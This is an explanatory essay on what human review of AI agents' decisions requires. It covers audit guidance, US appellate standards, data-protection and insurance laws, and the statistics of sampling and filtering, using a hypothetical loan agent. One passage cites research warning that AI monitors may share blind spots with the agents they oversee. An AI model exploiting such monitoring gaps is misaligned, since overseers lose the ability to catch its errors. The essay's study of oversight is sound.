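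The extent of the review should depend on the firm's other safeguards: the design of the tool, the tests it passed before the firm certified it for a particular use, and the training and rules for staff. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing shows less about how the tool will behave, so the review may need to be heavier. The firm also considers how well a review would catch the remaining faults, and how much a missed fault would harm the audit.

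### Two tools, two very different reviews

In the first of the FRC's two examples, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings. Auditors read these minutes to learn where the accounts might be at risk. The tool divides the minutes into labelled passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the meetings, and combines the results into one summary with citations.

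The firm is concerned that the tool will omit, distort or invent something. Its specialists write the prompts, which tell the language model to cite a passage for every point and to include a matter if in doubt. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and trains staff on the faults it found. It still requires the auditor to read the minutes herself to corroborate that the summary is complete and accurate. She must look more closely at the cited passages when a point conflicts with what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of risk.

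If the directors discussed a customer's threat to sue and the summary leaves this out, a reviewer can discover the omission only by reading the source, as with the landlord's letter.

The firm considered whether a more complex tool could make it unnecessary to read the minutes in full. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that having people read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence. Because the auditor still has to read everything, the firm can certify the tool with more faults than it would otherwise tolerate. The tool helps by directing her attention, and it may find themes she would miss.

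The firm in the second example makes nearly the opposite choice. Its tool scores each of a client's contracts for the risk that the client has recorded revenue wrongly, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. By default, nobody reviews individual scores. The auditors check whether the output as a whole fits their understanding of the client, answer questions the tool escalates, and watch for signs of wider problems as they test the selected contracts. Otherwise, the firm relies on its earlier testing and on the specialists who helped set the weights and the threshold.

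So a review that fits the FRC's guidance can involve reading every page of the source, or no separate check of most items.

### Leaving the extent to professional judgment

The FRC sets no minimum and leaves the extent of review to professional judgment. Its two examples support this approach because no single rule would suit both. Requiring auditors to always read the whole source would suit the minutes but defeat the purpose of the contract tool, which helps them decide which contracts to examine closely, while a rule loose enough for the contracts would be too weak for the minutes. The FRC is also concerned with the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion, so a firm may accept more faults in a tool's output if using it still reduces that risk more than the alternatives would.

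The argument against relying on professional judgment is that two firms with the same tool could choose very different reviews, and both could call the result professional judgment. A firm that wants to save money can easily persuade itself that its testing was good. Judgment also requires expertise that some firms lack. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and technology at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the guidance often refers to teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms don't have.

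In the same article Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, complains that the guidance confines automation bias to a single paragraph. The FRC mentions the bias in several places, so the complaint is a little unfair, but Clark is right that the coverage is thin. The FRC recommends training staff in "strategies for avoiding it" without describing any.

On balance, the FRC's choice seems reasonable for a profession with inspectors, detailed standards and long experience of supervising juniors. A lender that copied only the phrase "professional judgment" would have none of these to support it. It would do better to follow the firms in the examples, which decide what review each tool needs, write it down, and link it to test results that someone else can examine.

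### Three degrees of deference in US courts

When US judges review a decision, they first settle on a "standard of review", which determines how far they defer to whoever made it. The standard depends on the type of question and on who answered it.

Appeal judges review a trial court's answers to questions of law *de novo*, or afresh. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), the Supreme Court held that "no form of appellate deference is acceptable" when this standard applies. The judges normally work from the existing record and have read the decision they are reviewing. Unlike level 5, de novo review therefore doesn't require them to form a view before they know the earlier answer.

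Appeal courts review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error. Under *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), appeal judges overturn a finding if the entire evidence leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) adds that if the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them stands, even if the appeal judges would have chosen the other.

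Many findings of fact by government agencies, such as those in disability benefits decisions, get still more deference. The court asks whether they rest on substantial evidence, which *Consolidated Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1938) defined as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the conclusion. It must consider the whole record, including evidence against the agency's finding (*Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB*, 1951).

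A version of the bakery's loan in which the decline is debatable can show the difference. Suppose the agent noticed the refit but still recommends declining, because the work used up most of the bakery's savings and one bad month could cause a missed repayment. The file also shows steady takings in every month the shop was open.

- Under de novo review, the lender's reviewer weighs the evidence herself. She thinks the steady takings matter more than the thin savings, and approves the loan.
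- Under clear error, she would still have approved it, but she accepts that a careful lender could see it the other way. The decline stands. Now add a signed contract to supply a hotel, which would cover the repayments by itself. This leaves her firmly convinced that the agent is wrong, so she overturns the decline.
- Under substantial evidence, she asks only whether a reasonable lender could decline on this file. Even with the hotel contract one might, since the hotel could cancel and the savings are thin. The decline stands.

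If the agent had read the bakery's savings as $2,000 when the bank statement shows $20,000, its reason would fail under all three standards. Deference affects what the reviewer does when the evidence is open to argument, and she has to read the evidence to know whether it is. The summary reader also accepts the agent's recommendation, but he doesn't know whether the file supports it.

The two deferential standards differ less in practice than this example suggests. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court said that, except perhaps for the case before it, it had found no case in which a reviewing court conceded that choosing one standard over the other would have changed the outcome. A lender that wants reviewers to apply its rules consistently probably needs only two settings: "decide it yourself" and "accept it unless the evidence shows a mistake".

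Deference also needs a justification. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court pointed out that trial judges see and hear the witnesses and have long experience of finding facts, and that repeating their work would take a lot of effort and probably add little accuracy. A lending agent has no such advantage over a reviewer who can open the same documents. The best reason to defer to the agent is a good record in tests, which the FRC also relies on when it accepts lighter review. The lender could then defer on only some parts of a recommendation. It might accept the agent's reading of common bank statements unless something contradicts it, but have a person decide afresh whether a lease counts as "secure premises".

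Courts also have rules for decisions that reach the right result for the wrong reasons, as in the workshop's case. An appeal court can generally uphold a trial court's judgment on any ground that the record supports. When judges review a decision that rests on an agency's own discretion, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) limits them to the grounds the agency gave. The first rule would let the decline stand because of the landlord's letter, while the second would send the case back for a new decision with reasons that hold up. The second rule suits a lender better, because the lender sends its reasons to the applicant and she may act on them.

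### What each definition settles

The professions define review very differently, but each specifies what the reviewer should ask, what she should consult, how far she should defer and what she may conclude.

| Type of review | Question | Material | Deference | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review engagement | Does anything suggest a material misstatement? | Mainly managers' answers and comparisons of figures | Answers count as evidence, but the accountant must question inconsistencies | Nothing came to our attention |
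| Audit | Are the accounts free of material misstatement? | Enough evidence for a high level of assurance | Little; the auditor tests what managers say | The accounts give a true and fair view |
| Senior's review of a junior | Did the work meet its objectives and support the conclusion? | The junior's documented work | Varies with risk and the junior's ability | The work supports the conclusion |
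| FRC's review of AI output | Is the output fit for use, complete, accurate and consistent? | The output, and the sources where the firm requires it | Varies with the tool's test results and other safeguards | The output is fit for this use |
| De novo | What is the right answer? | The record | None | This is the right answer |
| Clear error | Am I firmly convinced of a mistake? | The entire record | Considerable | There is no clear mistake |
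| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person conclude this? | The entire record | Usually the most | The evidence is adequate |

Promises of human review are most often wrong about the last column. A reviewer at the lender who applied the clear-error standard can report that she found no clear mistake, but not that she would have declined the loan herself. The bakery's owner will probably take "a person reviewed this decision" to mean that the reviewer would also have declined it.

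### Where the comparison breaks down

A senior auditor can ask a junior what she did and why. The FRC expects less experienced staff to raise questions with senior colleagues as the work goes on, and the PCAOB's rules require each team member to raise significant disagreements or concerns. A reviewer can question an agent too, but the reasons it displays may not be what produced its recommendation. People also rationalise, but a senior who has worked with a junior for two years has some idea of when to doubt her, and she won't change overnight as an agent can when its supplier updates the model. The FRC suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool after an update that materially alters its performance.

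In an appeal, the losing side searches the record for mistakes and the other side answers, so the judges don't have to find every weakness themselves. This scrutiny matters even when the judges defer to the original decision. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert on jobs testified against a man claiming disability benefits but refused to hand over the private survey data behind her figures. The Supreme Court held that such testimony can still count as substantial evidence, but the man's lawyer had been able to cross-examine her. Nobody cross-examines the lender's agent on the bakery's behalf. The 300 approvals are even less likely to be challenged, since an applicant who gets a loan has no reason to object.

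The closest judicial parallel to an agent may be the US magistrate judge, who in some matters only recommends a result to a district judge. The district judge must decide afresh any part of the recommendation that a party objects to. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Arn* (1985) that the governing statute doesn't require the district judge to review a recommendation if nobody objects. That works because both parties receive the recommendation and have time to respond. The bakery's owner hears nothing until the lender has decided, so the lender's reviewers can't rely on objections to tell them what to review.

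The other large difference is volume. Most decisions never reach an appeal court, so its judges have time to read the record in those that do, whereas the lender promises to review every recommendation. An agent also tends to repeat its mistakes across files, such as misreading a bank statement's layout. But unlike a court, the lender can run the same agent on hundreds of files with known answers and measure how often it is wrong.

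## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The depth of a human review can determine which legal duties apply to a decision. Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, and under California rules that take effect in January 2027, a decision with too little human involvement counts as automated even if a person approved it. The organisation then has extra duties towards the person affected, such as telling them about the decision and letting them contest it.

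The hypothetical lender might assume that the batch approver's click keeps the bakery's decline outside these rules. But if one click were enough, any organisation could escape the rules by paying somebody to click, so regulators and courts ask what the person actually did. (These laws protect people, not companies. Assume from here on that the bakery's owner is a sole trader who applied in her own name.)

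### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, came into force on February 5, 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of credit, the organisation must provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance for the person to put their case, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. The previous law prohibited most decisions of this kind, whereas the new one permits most of them but keeps tighter conditions for those based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

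The Act of Parliament that introduced Article 22A doesn't define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone applying the test consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The data protection regulator is responsible for explaining the word. That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office until September 30, 2026, when a new body took over its functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still uses the initials ICO.

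The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM. It lists what the human should do or have:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
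- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision about an individual. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must review each decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how the person took part. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

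The ICO also distinguishes software that makes a decision from software that applies a fixed rule. If a shop owner chooses not to accept a type of payment card, the decision is the owner's even though software rejects the card. A lettings platform's software makes the decision itself when it weighs someone's rental history and behaviour and blocks a lease. The lender's agent also makes a decision when it concludes that the bakery's repayment is doubtful.

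In one of the guidance's examples of sufficient involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's frequent lateness, and an HR manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The example is of limited help because it uses the word "review" to explain what meaningful review is. The manager may have confirmed the times, asked whether a warning was fair given a train strike, or just read the flag.

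In the bakery example, the criteria clearly exclude the batch approver. The summary reader probably fails too, since he never looked at the data behind the decline. The reason tester passes, but the account reader is harder to classify. She read the relevant data and confirmed the fall in takings, but she didn't ask whether it justified a decline. In its separate study of employers, the ICO says involvement is missing when people apply a system's outcome without meaningful consideration of whether it was appropriate. By that wording, the account reader might fail despite spending an hour carefully checking the figures.

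The ICO consulted on the draft from March 31 to May 29, 2026, and expected to publish the final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The older guidance stays in place until the new text is final. Since May 12 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027.

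The ICO has begun to apply the test to agents. It called for evidence on them in October 2026, and guidance based on the responses is due in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a post by Malcolm (2026), one of its executive directors. Until then, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful. A reviewer who saw only the final recommendation on the bicycle workshop, for example, would have had no part in the agent's choice of documents.

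### What employers took to be involvement

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The law firm A&O Shearman puts the number at over 30. The ICO published its findings on the same day as the draft guidance.

Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. A typical tool analysed written applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter had set. Employers said they required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who advanced to the next stage. They considered this meaningful human involvement.

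The ICO disagrees in *Meaningful human involvement*, the study's chapter on this question. It often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated.

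This is a level 1 review. The manager had the authority to advance a candidate marked red, and the answers were available, so the review formally met most of the ICO's criteria, but the manager did not read the answers. The same manager may have properly reviewed a successful candidate in the same recruitment round, so one process can produce both automated and human decisions.

The ICO contrasts this with an example of meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and responses, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. Employers can either work this way for every candidate or accept that their decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

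The study can't show how common the problem is, because it covers only about 30 employers and the chapter reports its findings in words like "most" and "frequently", without counts. The chapter does cite a survey of 1,000 UK-based HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

The ICO's study of employers casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in the ICO's study would also have said they did not use it, and the ICO thinks many of them were wrong. The same caution applies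 to another survey in the assessment, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, because respondents did not have to say what a check consisted of.

### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's rule is older and formally stricter. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view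 and contest the decision.

A token review can make a decision unlawful in the EU, whereas in the UK it mostly adds duties. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation that routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result is still making automated decisions. The authorities also want an organisation to record how much human involvement there was and at what stage, as part of its privacy risk assessment.

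The most important court ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that the companies it supplied with scores made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how the score worked,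 and SCHUFA, which did, would have no duty to explain.

For a lender that buys its agent from a supplier, the ruling could mean that the supplier's recommendation already counts as the decision. The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the agent can't settle whether a lender's reliance qualifies, since a careful reviewer could produce the same rate as the batch approver, so a court would need evidence of what the lender's staff did.

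In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on that kind of evidence in a case brought by Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud, and said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases and that at least two employees had to agree. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court rejected it, holding that the human involvement Uber had described was little more than symbolic. Requiring two employees to agree doesn't help a company show meaningful review if nobody can establish what either of them considered.

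The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for telling them too little about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, suspected fraud or low customer ratings led to automatic temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the case. According to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, Uber has appealed and says that people are now involved in such decisions. Because the authority found no human involvement, the case gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

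An organisation must also explain any decision that counts as automated. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have the right to learn the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. A company that regards these as a trade secret must submit them to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. If the lender wrongly classes its declines as human decisions, the bakery's owner won't get this explanation either.

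### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

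Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do, and neither article requires anyone to open the bakery's file. A lender could buy a well-designed agent and train its staff properly, and they could still overlook the refit.

The Act's most specific review rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's logs must also identify those people. "Separately" could mean that each person examines the images without knowing the other's answer, or only that each presses a button. The two-person rule does not apply in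 law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are areas where police and border officers would have most use for it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most of the uses listed above, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

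### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
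3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any part is missing and the decision is significant, such as one about lending, housing, employment or healthcare, the business must tell people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and give them access to information about how it used the technology. It must also assess the risks. The duties for automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027.

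The second condition excludes the summary reader, because the bank statements surely count as "other relevant information". The account reader satisfies more of the definition, but it is debatable whether "analyse" also requires her to question the agent's inference.

*FSOR Appendix B* summarises the many requests to change this definition and gives the replies of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules. Some businesses found the definition too vague. They wanted "relevant" information changed to "necessary" information, arguing that a reviewer could never get through everything relevant. They also suggested that a reviewer should only need to know how to analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each result. The agency refused, replying that the definition has to work for many industries and situations, and that it clearly doesn't require reviewers to go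 through "all" information.

Other commenters found it too loose. They warned that companies would claim an exemption after "even glancing involvement" by a human, and that reviewers tend to over-rely on automated systems. Some compared it to New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which they said businesses had avoided in the same way. One proposal would have required that reviewers have enough resources and time as well as authority, and that the developer give them a thorough description of the technology's decision-making logic.

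The agency refused that too. It called the definition a "performance-based standard" and said that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. A business that merely declares itself exempt would be breaking the law. The reply supports the argument that a two-second glance isn't analysis, but it is the agency's explanation, not part of the rule, and it doesn't specify how much time is necessary.

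The agency described its approach as consistent with Colorado's. But Colorado's privacy rules, in force since 2023, distinguish "human involved" from "human reviewed" processing, and California's do not. In "human involved" processing, a person gives meaningful consideration to the data or the output and can change the outcome. In "human reviewed" processing, a person looks at the data or the output but does not meet that standard. Colorado lets people opt out of "human reviewed" processing much as they can opt out of full automation, so human review alone does not remove the right to opt out.

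### Cigna and the laws on denying medical claims

Health insurers in many US states must have a doctor review a claim before they deny it on medical grounds. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong investigated how the insurer Cigna did this in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum). Cigna's system, called PXDX, checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system flagged the claim, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit fifty.

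Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The patients received letters denying payment on medical grounds. One patient, himself a doctor, was denied payment for a vitamin D test in a letter that carried a Cigna medical director's signature.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and could automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That is a reasonable use of software, and comparing codes may need very little medical judgment. But Cigna's account doesn't explain why a doctor had to sign, unless the signature was meant to represent a judgment the doctor hadn't made.

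In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California in July 2023, patients argue that their insurance plans promise that a medical director will decide whether care is necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue, finding it plausible that Cigna's process broke that promise. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

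California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates insurers' use of AI. It bars AI systems and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may determine whether care is necessary, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history as applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

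This rule is much more concrete than "meaningful involvement" because it specifies the material a reviewer must consider. A doctor who looks only at the mismatch between two codes hasn't considered the patient's history, even if she spends a long time on it.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial before the insurer rejects a claim or a request for prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The word "individually" means the director can't review denials in batches. The requirement of independence resembles level 5 on the six-level scale but is weaker, since the director may read the recommendation first. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because a director who follows the software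 and glances at the patient's chart could say that she relied on both.

Neither state law applies to every patient, because state insurance rules generally don't govern health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large share of American workers.

### The rules side by side

The table combines each statute with the regulator's guidance on it where there is any. The UK entries are from a draft.

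| Regime | Competence | Information | Analysis | Authority | Timing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Relevant data and factors | Active assessment, not a token gesture | To alter the decision | Before it affects the person | How the human took part |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Meaningful, not token | To change the decision | No exact point | Degree and stage of involvement |
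| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Enough to interpret the output | None for each case, except biometric matches | To disregard or reverse the output | During use; before acting on a biometric match | System logs; verifiers of biometric matches |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | "Review and analyze" | To make or change the decision | No exact point | Not in the definition |
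| California SB 1120 | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | Provider's recommendation, history, circumstances | "Reviewing and considering" | To determine necessity | Before denial, delay or change | Insurer's written policies on the tool |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Not specified | Independent medical judgment | To decide on the denial | Before denial | Not specified |

The regimes agree most on authority, which is also the easiest element to write down. An organisation can satisfy it with a line in a job description. Analysis is the least defined element. The UK and EU rules mainly exclude token gestures, California doesn't specify how analysis differs from reading, and SB 1120 lists the documents to consider but not what "considering" them involves. Arizona has the strongest wording on the reviewer's judgment but doesn't list the documents it should be based on.

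No regime in the table sets a minimum time for review. California's health insurance law sets only a maximum time for the insurer to decide.

None of these tests expressly requires the reviewer to judge the system's reasoning either. The ICO comes closest when it asks whether somebody considered if the automated decision was appropriate, and California's word "analyze" could be read the same way. SB 1120 and HB 2175 require the clinician to reach a medical judgment, which may or may not involve checking the software's reasons. In the workshop's case, a reviewer who found the landlord's letter and declined the loan could have been meaningfully involved under most of these tests, even if they left both of the agent's false reasons in the letter to the owner.

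### Open standards and token compliance

Legislators have good reasons to leave "meaningful" and "analyze" open. The same law has to cover a credit limit, a job application and a kidney transplant, and a fixed procedure would be excessive for some decisions and inadequate for others. If the law required ten minutes for each of the lender's 400 weekly recommendations, review would take 67 hours a week, most of it spent on approvals that nobody disputes. Ten minutes would still be too short for the bakery's case, in which the reason tester took an hour to find the refit. Under an open standard, a court can at least consider whether the reviewer read anything before deciding.

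Disputes over whether a review was meaningful hardly ever reach a court. An organisation decides for itself whether its review is meaningful, and it saves money and avoids duties by deciding that it is. The employers in the ICO's study didn't need to be dishonest to get this wrong. They had a dashboard, a manager and a training course, and concluded that they had human involvement. A rejected candidate can't easily correct them, because a company that believes humans make its decisions won't send the notice that would tell her they were automated. California's agency is right that businesses can't lawfully exempt themselves, but nobody can enforce that rule against a business without first finding out that it has done so.

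On balance, the critics have the better case about analysis but not about time. SB 1120 names the material a reviewer must consider without setting how long the review must take, and laws for other sectors could do the same. A lending rule, for example, could require the reviewer to consider the applicant's accounts and anything the applicant submitted to explain them. The UK could do this without a new Act, because ministers can make regulations under Article 22D specifying cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

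Review time is more useful as evidence than as a requirement. Even without a statutory minimum, it's clear that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't considered the patient's history. But a court can't infer from a log showing ten minutes on a file that the reviewer spent them reading it.

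## Which items and which steps are reviewed

The laws above mostly govern what a reviewer does with a case once she has it. The organisation must first decide which cases she gets, which part of the agent's work she sees, and whether she sees it before or after it takes effect. These three choices set the scope of a review, and what "reviewed" means depends on each of them.

Suppose the hypothetical lender announces that people review its agent's work on loans. That is true if a reviewer reads 30 of the week's 400 files after the letters have gone out, and also if she approves the agent's plan for every file before the agent has opened a document. In the first case, probably nobody has looked at the bakery's application. In the second, the reviewer has looked at it, but before the agent made a recommendation she could disagree with.

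### Choosing the cases

An organisation can review every case, a random sample, the cases above a threshold, or the cases that a filter flags as doubtful. Reviewing every case treats all applicants alike, but the account reader's fifteen minutes per file already came to 100 hours a week. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, approval without an examination that could have changed the result. It recommends sorting actions by risk, so that an agent may read data without approval, needs one reviewer for a low-risk change, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

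The lender could review only the 60 large loans that the agent wants to approve. This threshold makes sense if the lender is worried about its own losses, because refusing a good customer doesn't show up as a loss in its accounts. But it excludes all 100 declines, including the bakery's. A lender that also cares about wrongly refused applicants needs a second threshold for declines, such as reviewing every case that narrowly missed a criterion.

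The figure compared with the threshold should also come from a source other than the agent. If the agent misreads a $750,000 request as $75,000, the loan falls below the threshold because of an error that a reviewer should have caught.

### What a random sample can show

Let p be the share of the agent's recommendations that contain an error. One recommendation picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

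chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a reviewer checks 30 files and the error rate is 5%, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only three in four, the rate she can detect drops to 3.75% and her chance of finding one drops to about 68%. At an error rate of 1%, 30 files give only a 26% chance even if she recognises every error, and the lender would need 299 files to reach 95%.

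Even if the reviewer finds no errors in her 30 files, the agent may still be fairly bad, because a clean sample can occur by luck. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, which is 9.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, here 3/30 or 10%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a clean sample of 30, as many as 40 of the week's 400 recommendations could therefore still be wrong. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean files.

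It also matters where the lender draws its sample. Suppose that five of the 100 declines are wrong and all 300 approvals are sound. Thirty files from the whole list then have about a 32% chance of including a faulty one, whereas thirty from the declines alone have about an 84% chance. (This beats the formula's 79% because 30 files are a large part of 100.)

Reviewing a sample tests the agent and the process around it, but doesn't directly help an applicant whose file isn't drawn. The bakery's file has a 7.5% chance of being among 30 drawn from 400. The ICO's draft guidance likewise doesn't count spot checks as human involvement in the unchecked decisions. The bakery could still benefit if the reviewer found another shop whose takings had stopped during a refit, and the lender then searched all its recent declines for months with no takings. That search would be a second review with a different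 scope, and someone would have to order it.

### Reviewing what a filter flags

A filter can direct reviewers to the files most likely to be wrong, which makes much better use of their time than a random sample. The drawback is that a reviewer can catch only what the filter passes on. If the filter flags 80% of errors and the reviewer catches 75% of those, together they catch:

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%

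In a week with 20 faulty recommendations, the filter flags 16 for review and the reviewer corrects 12. The other eight take effect, four because she missed the fault and four because she never saw them. Even if she made no mistakes, she would catch only 16.

The four unflagged errors are the hardest to deal with because they look just like sound recommendations in the lender's records. Someone has to sample the unflagged files to find them. If the filter flagged 80 files, the other 320 contain those four errors, and a sample of 30 has about a 33% chance of including at least one. Over four such weeks, the chance rises to about 79%.

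Multiplying the two rates works only if the lender measured the 75% on flagged errors. Filters tend to flag the obvious mistakes, so the same reviewer would probably do worse on the errors they leave unflagged. The filter may also fail on the same cases as the agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. At the lender, a filter built on the agent's own model might misread the same bank's statements as the agent and flag nothing.

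### When the agent decides what to escalate

Many organisations let the agent decide which cases are difficult enough to refer to a person. This works reasonably well when the agent can identify a case as doubtful, such as when a scan is smudged or two documents disagree, but badly when it makes a mistake confidently. When the agent read the bicycle workshop's $1,200 repayment as $2,100, it had a clear figure and no reason to refer the case.

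Suppose that ten of the week's 20 errors are in cases that the agent can identify as doubtful, and the other ten are confident mistakes. The agent refers eight of the first ten to the reviewer and none of the others. She again catches 75% of the errors she sees, but that is now six of the 20, or 30%, which is half as many as the lender caught before.

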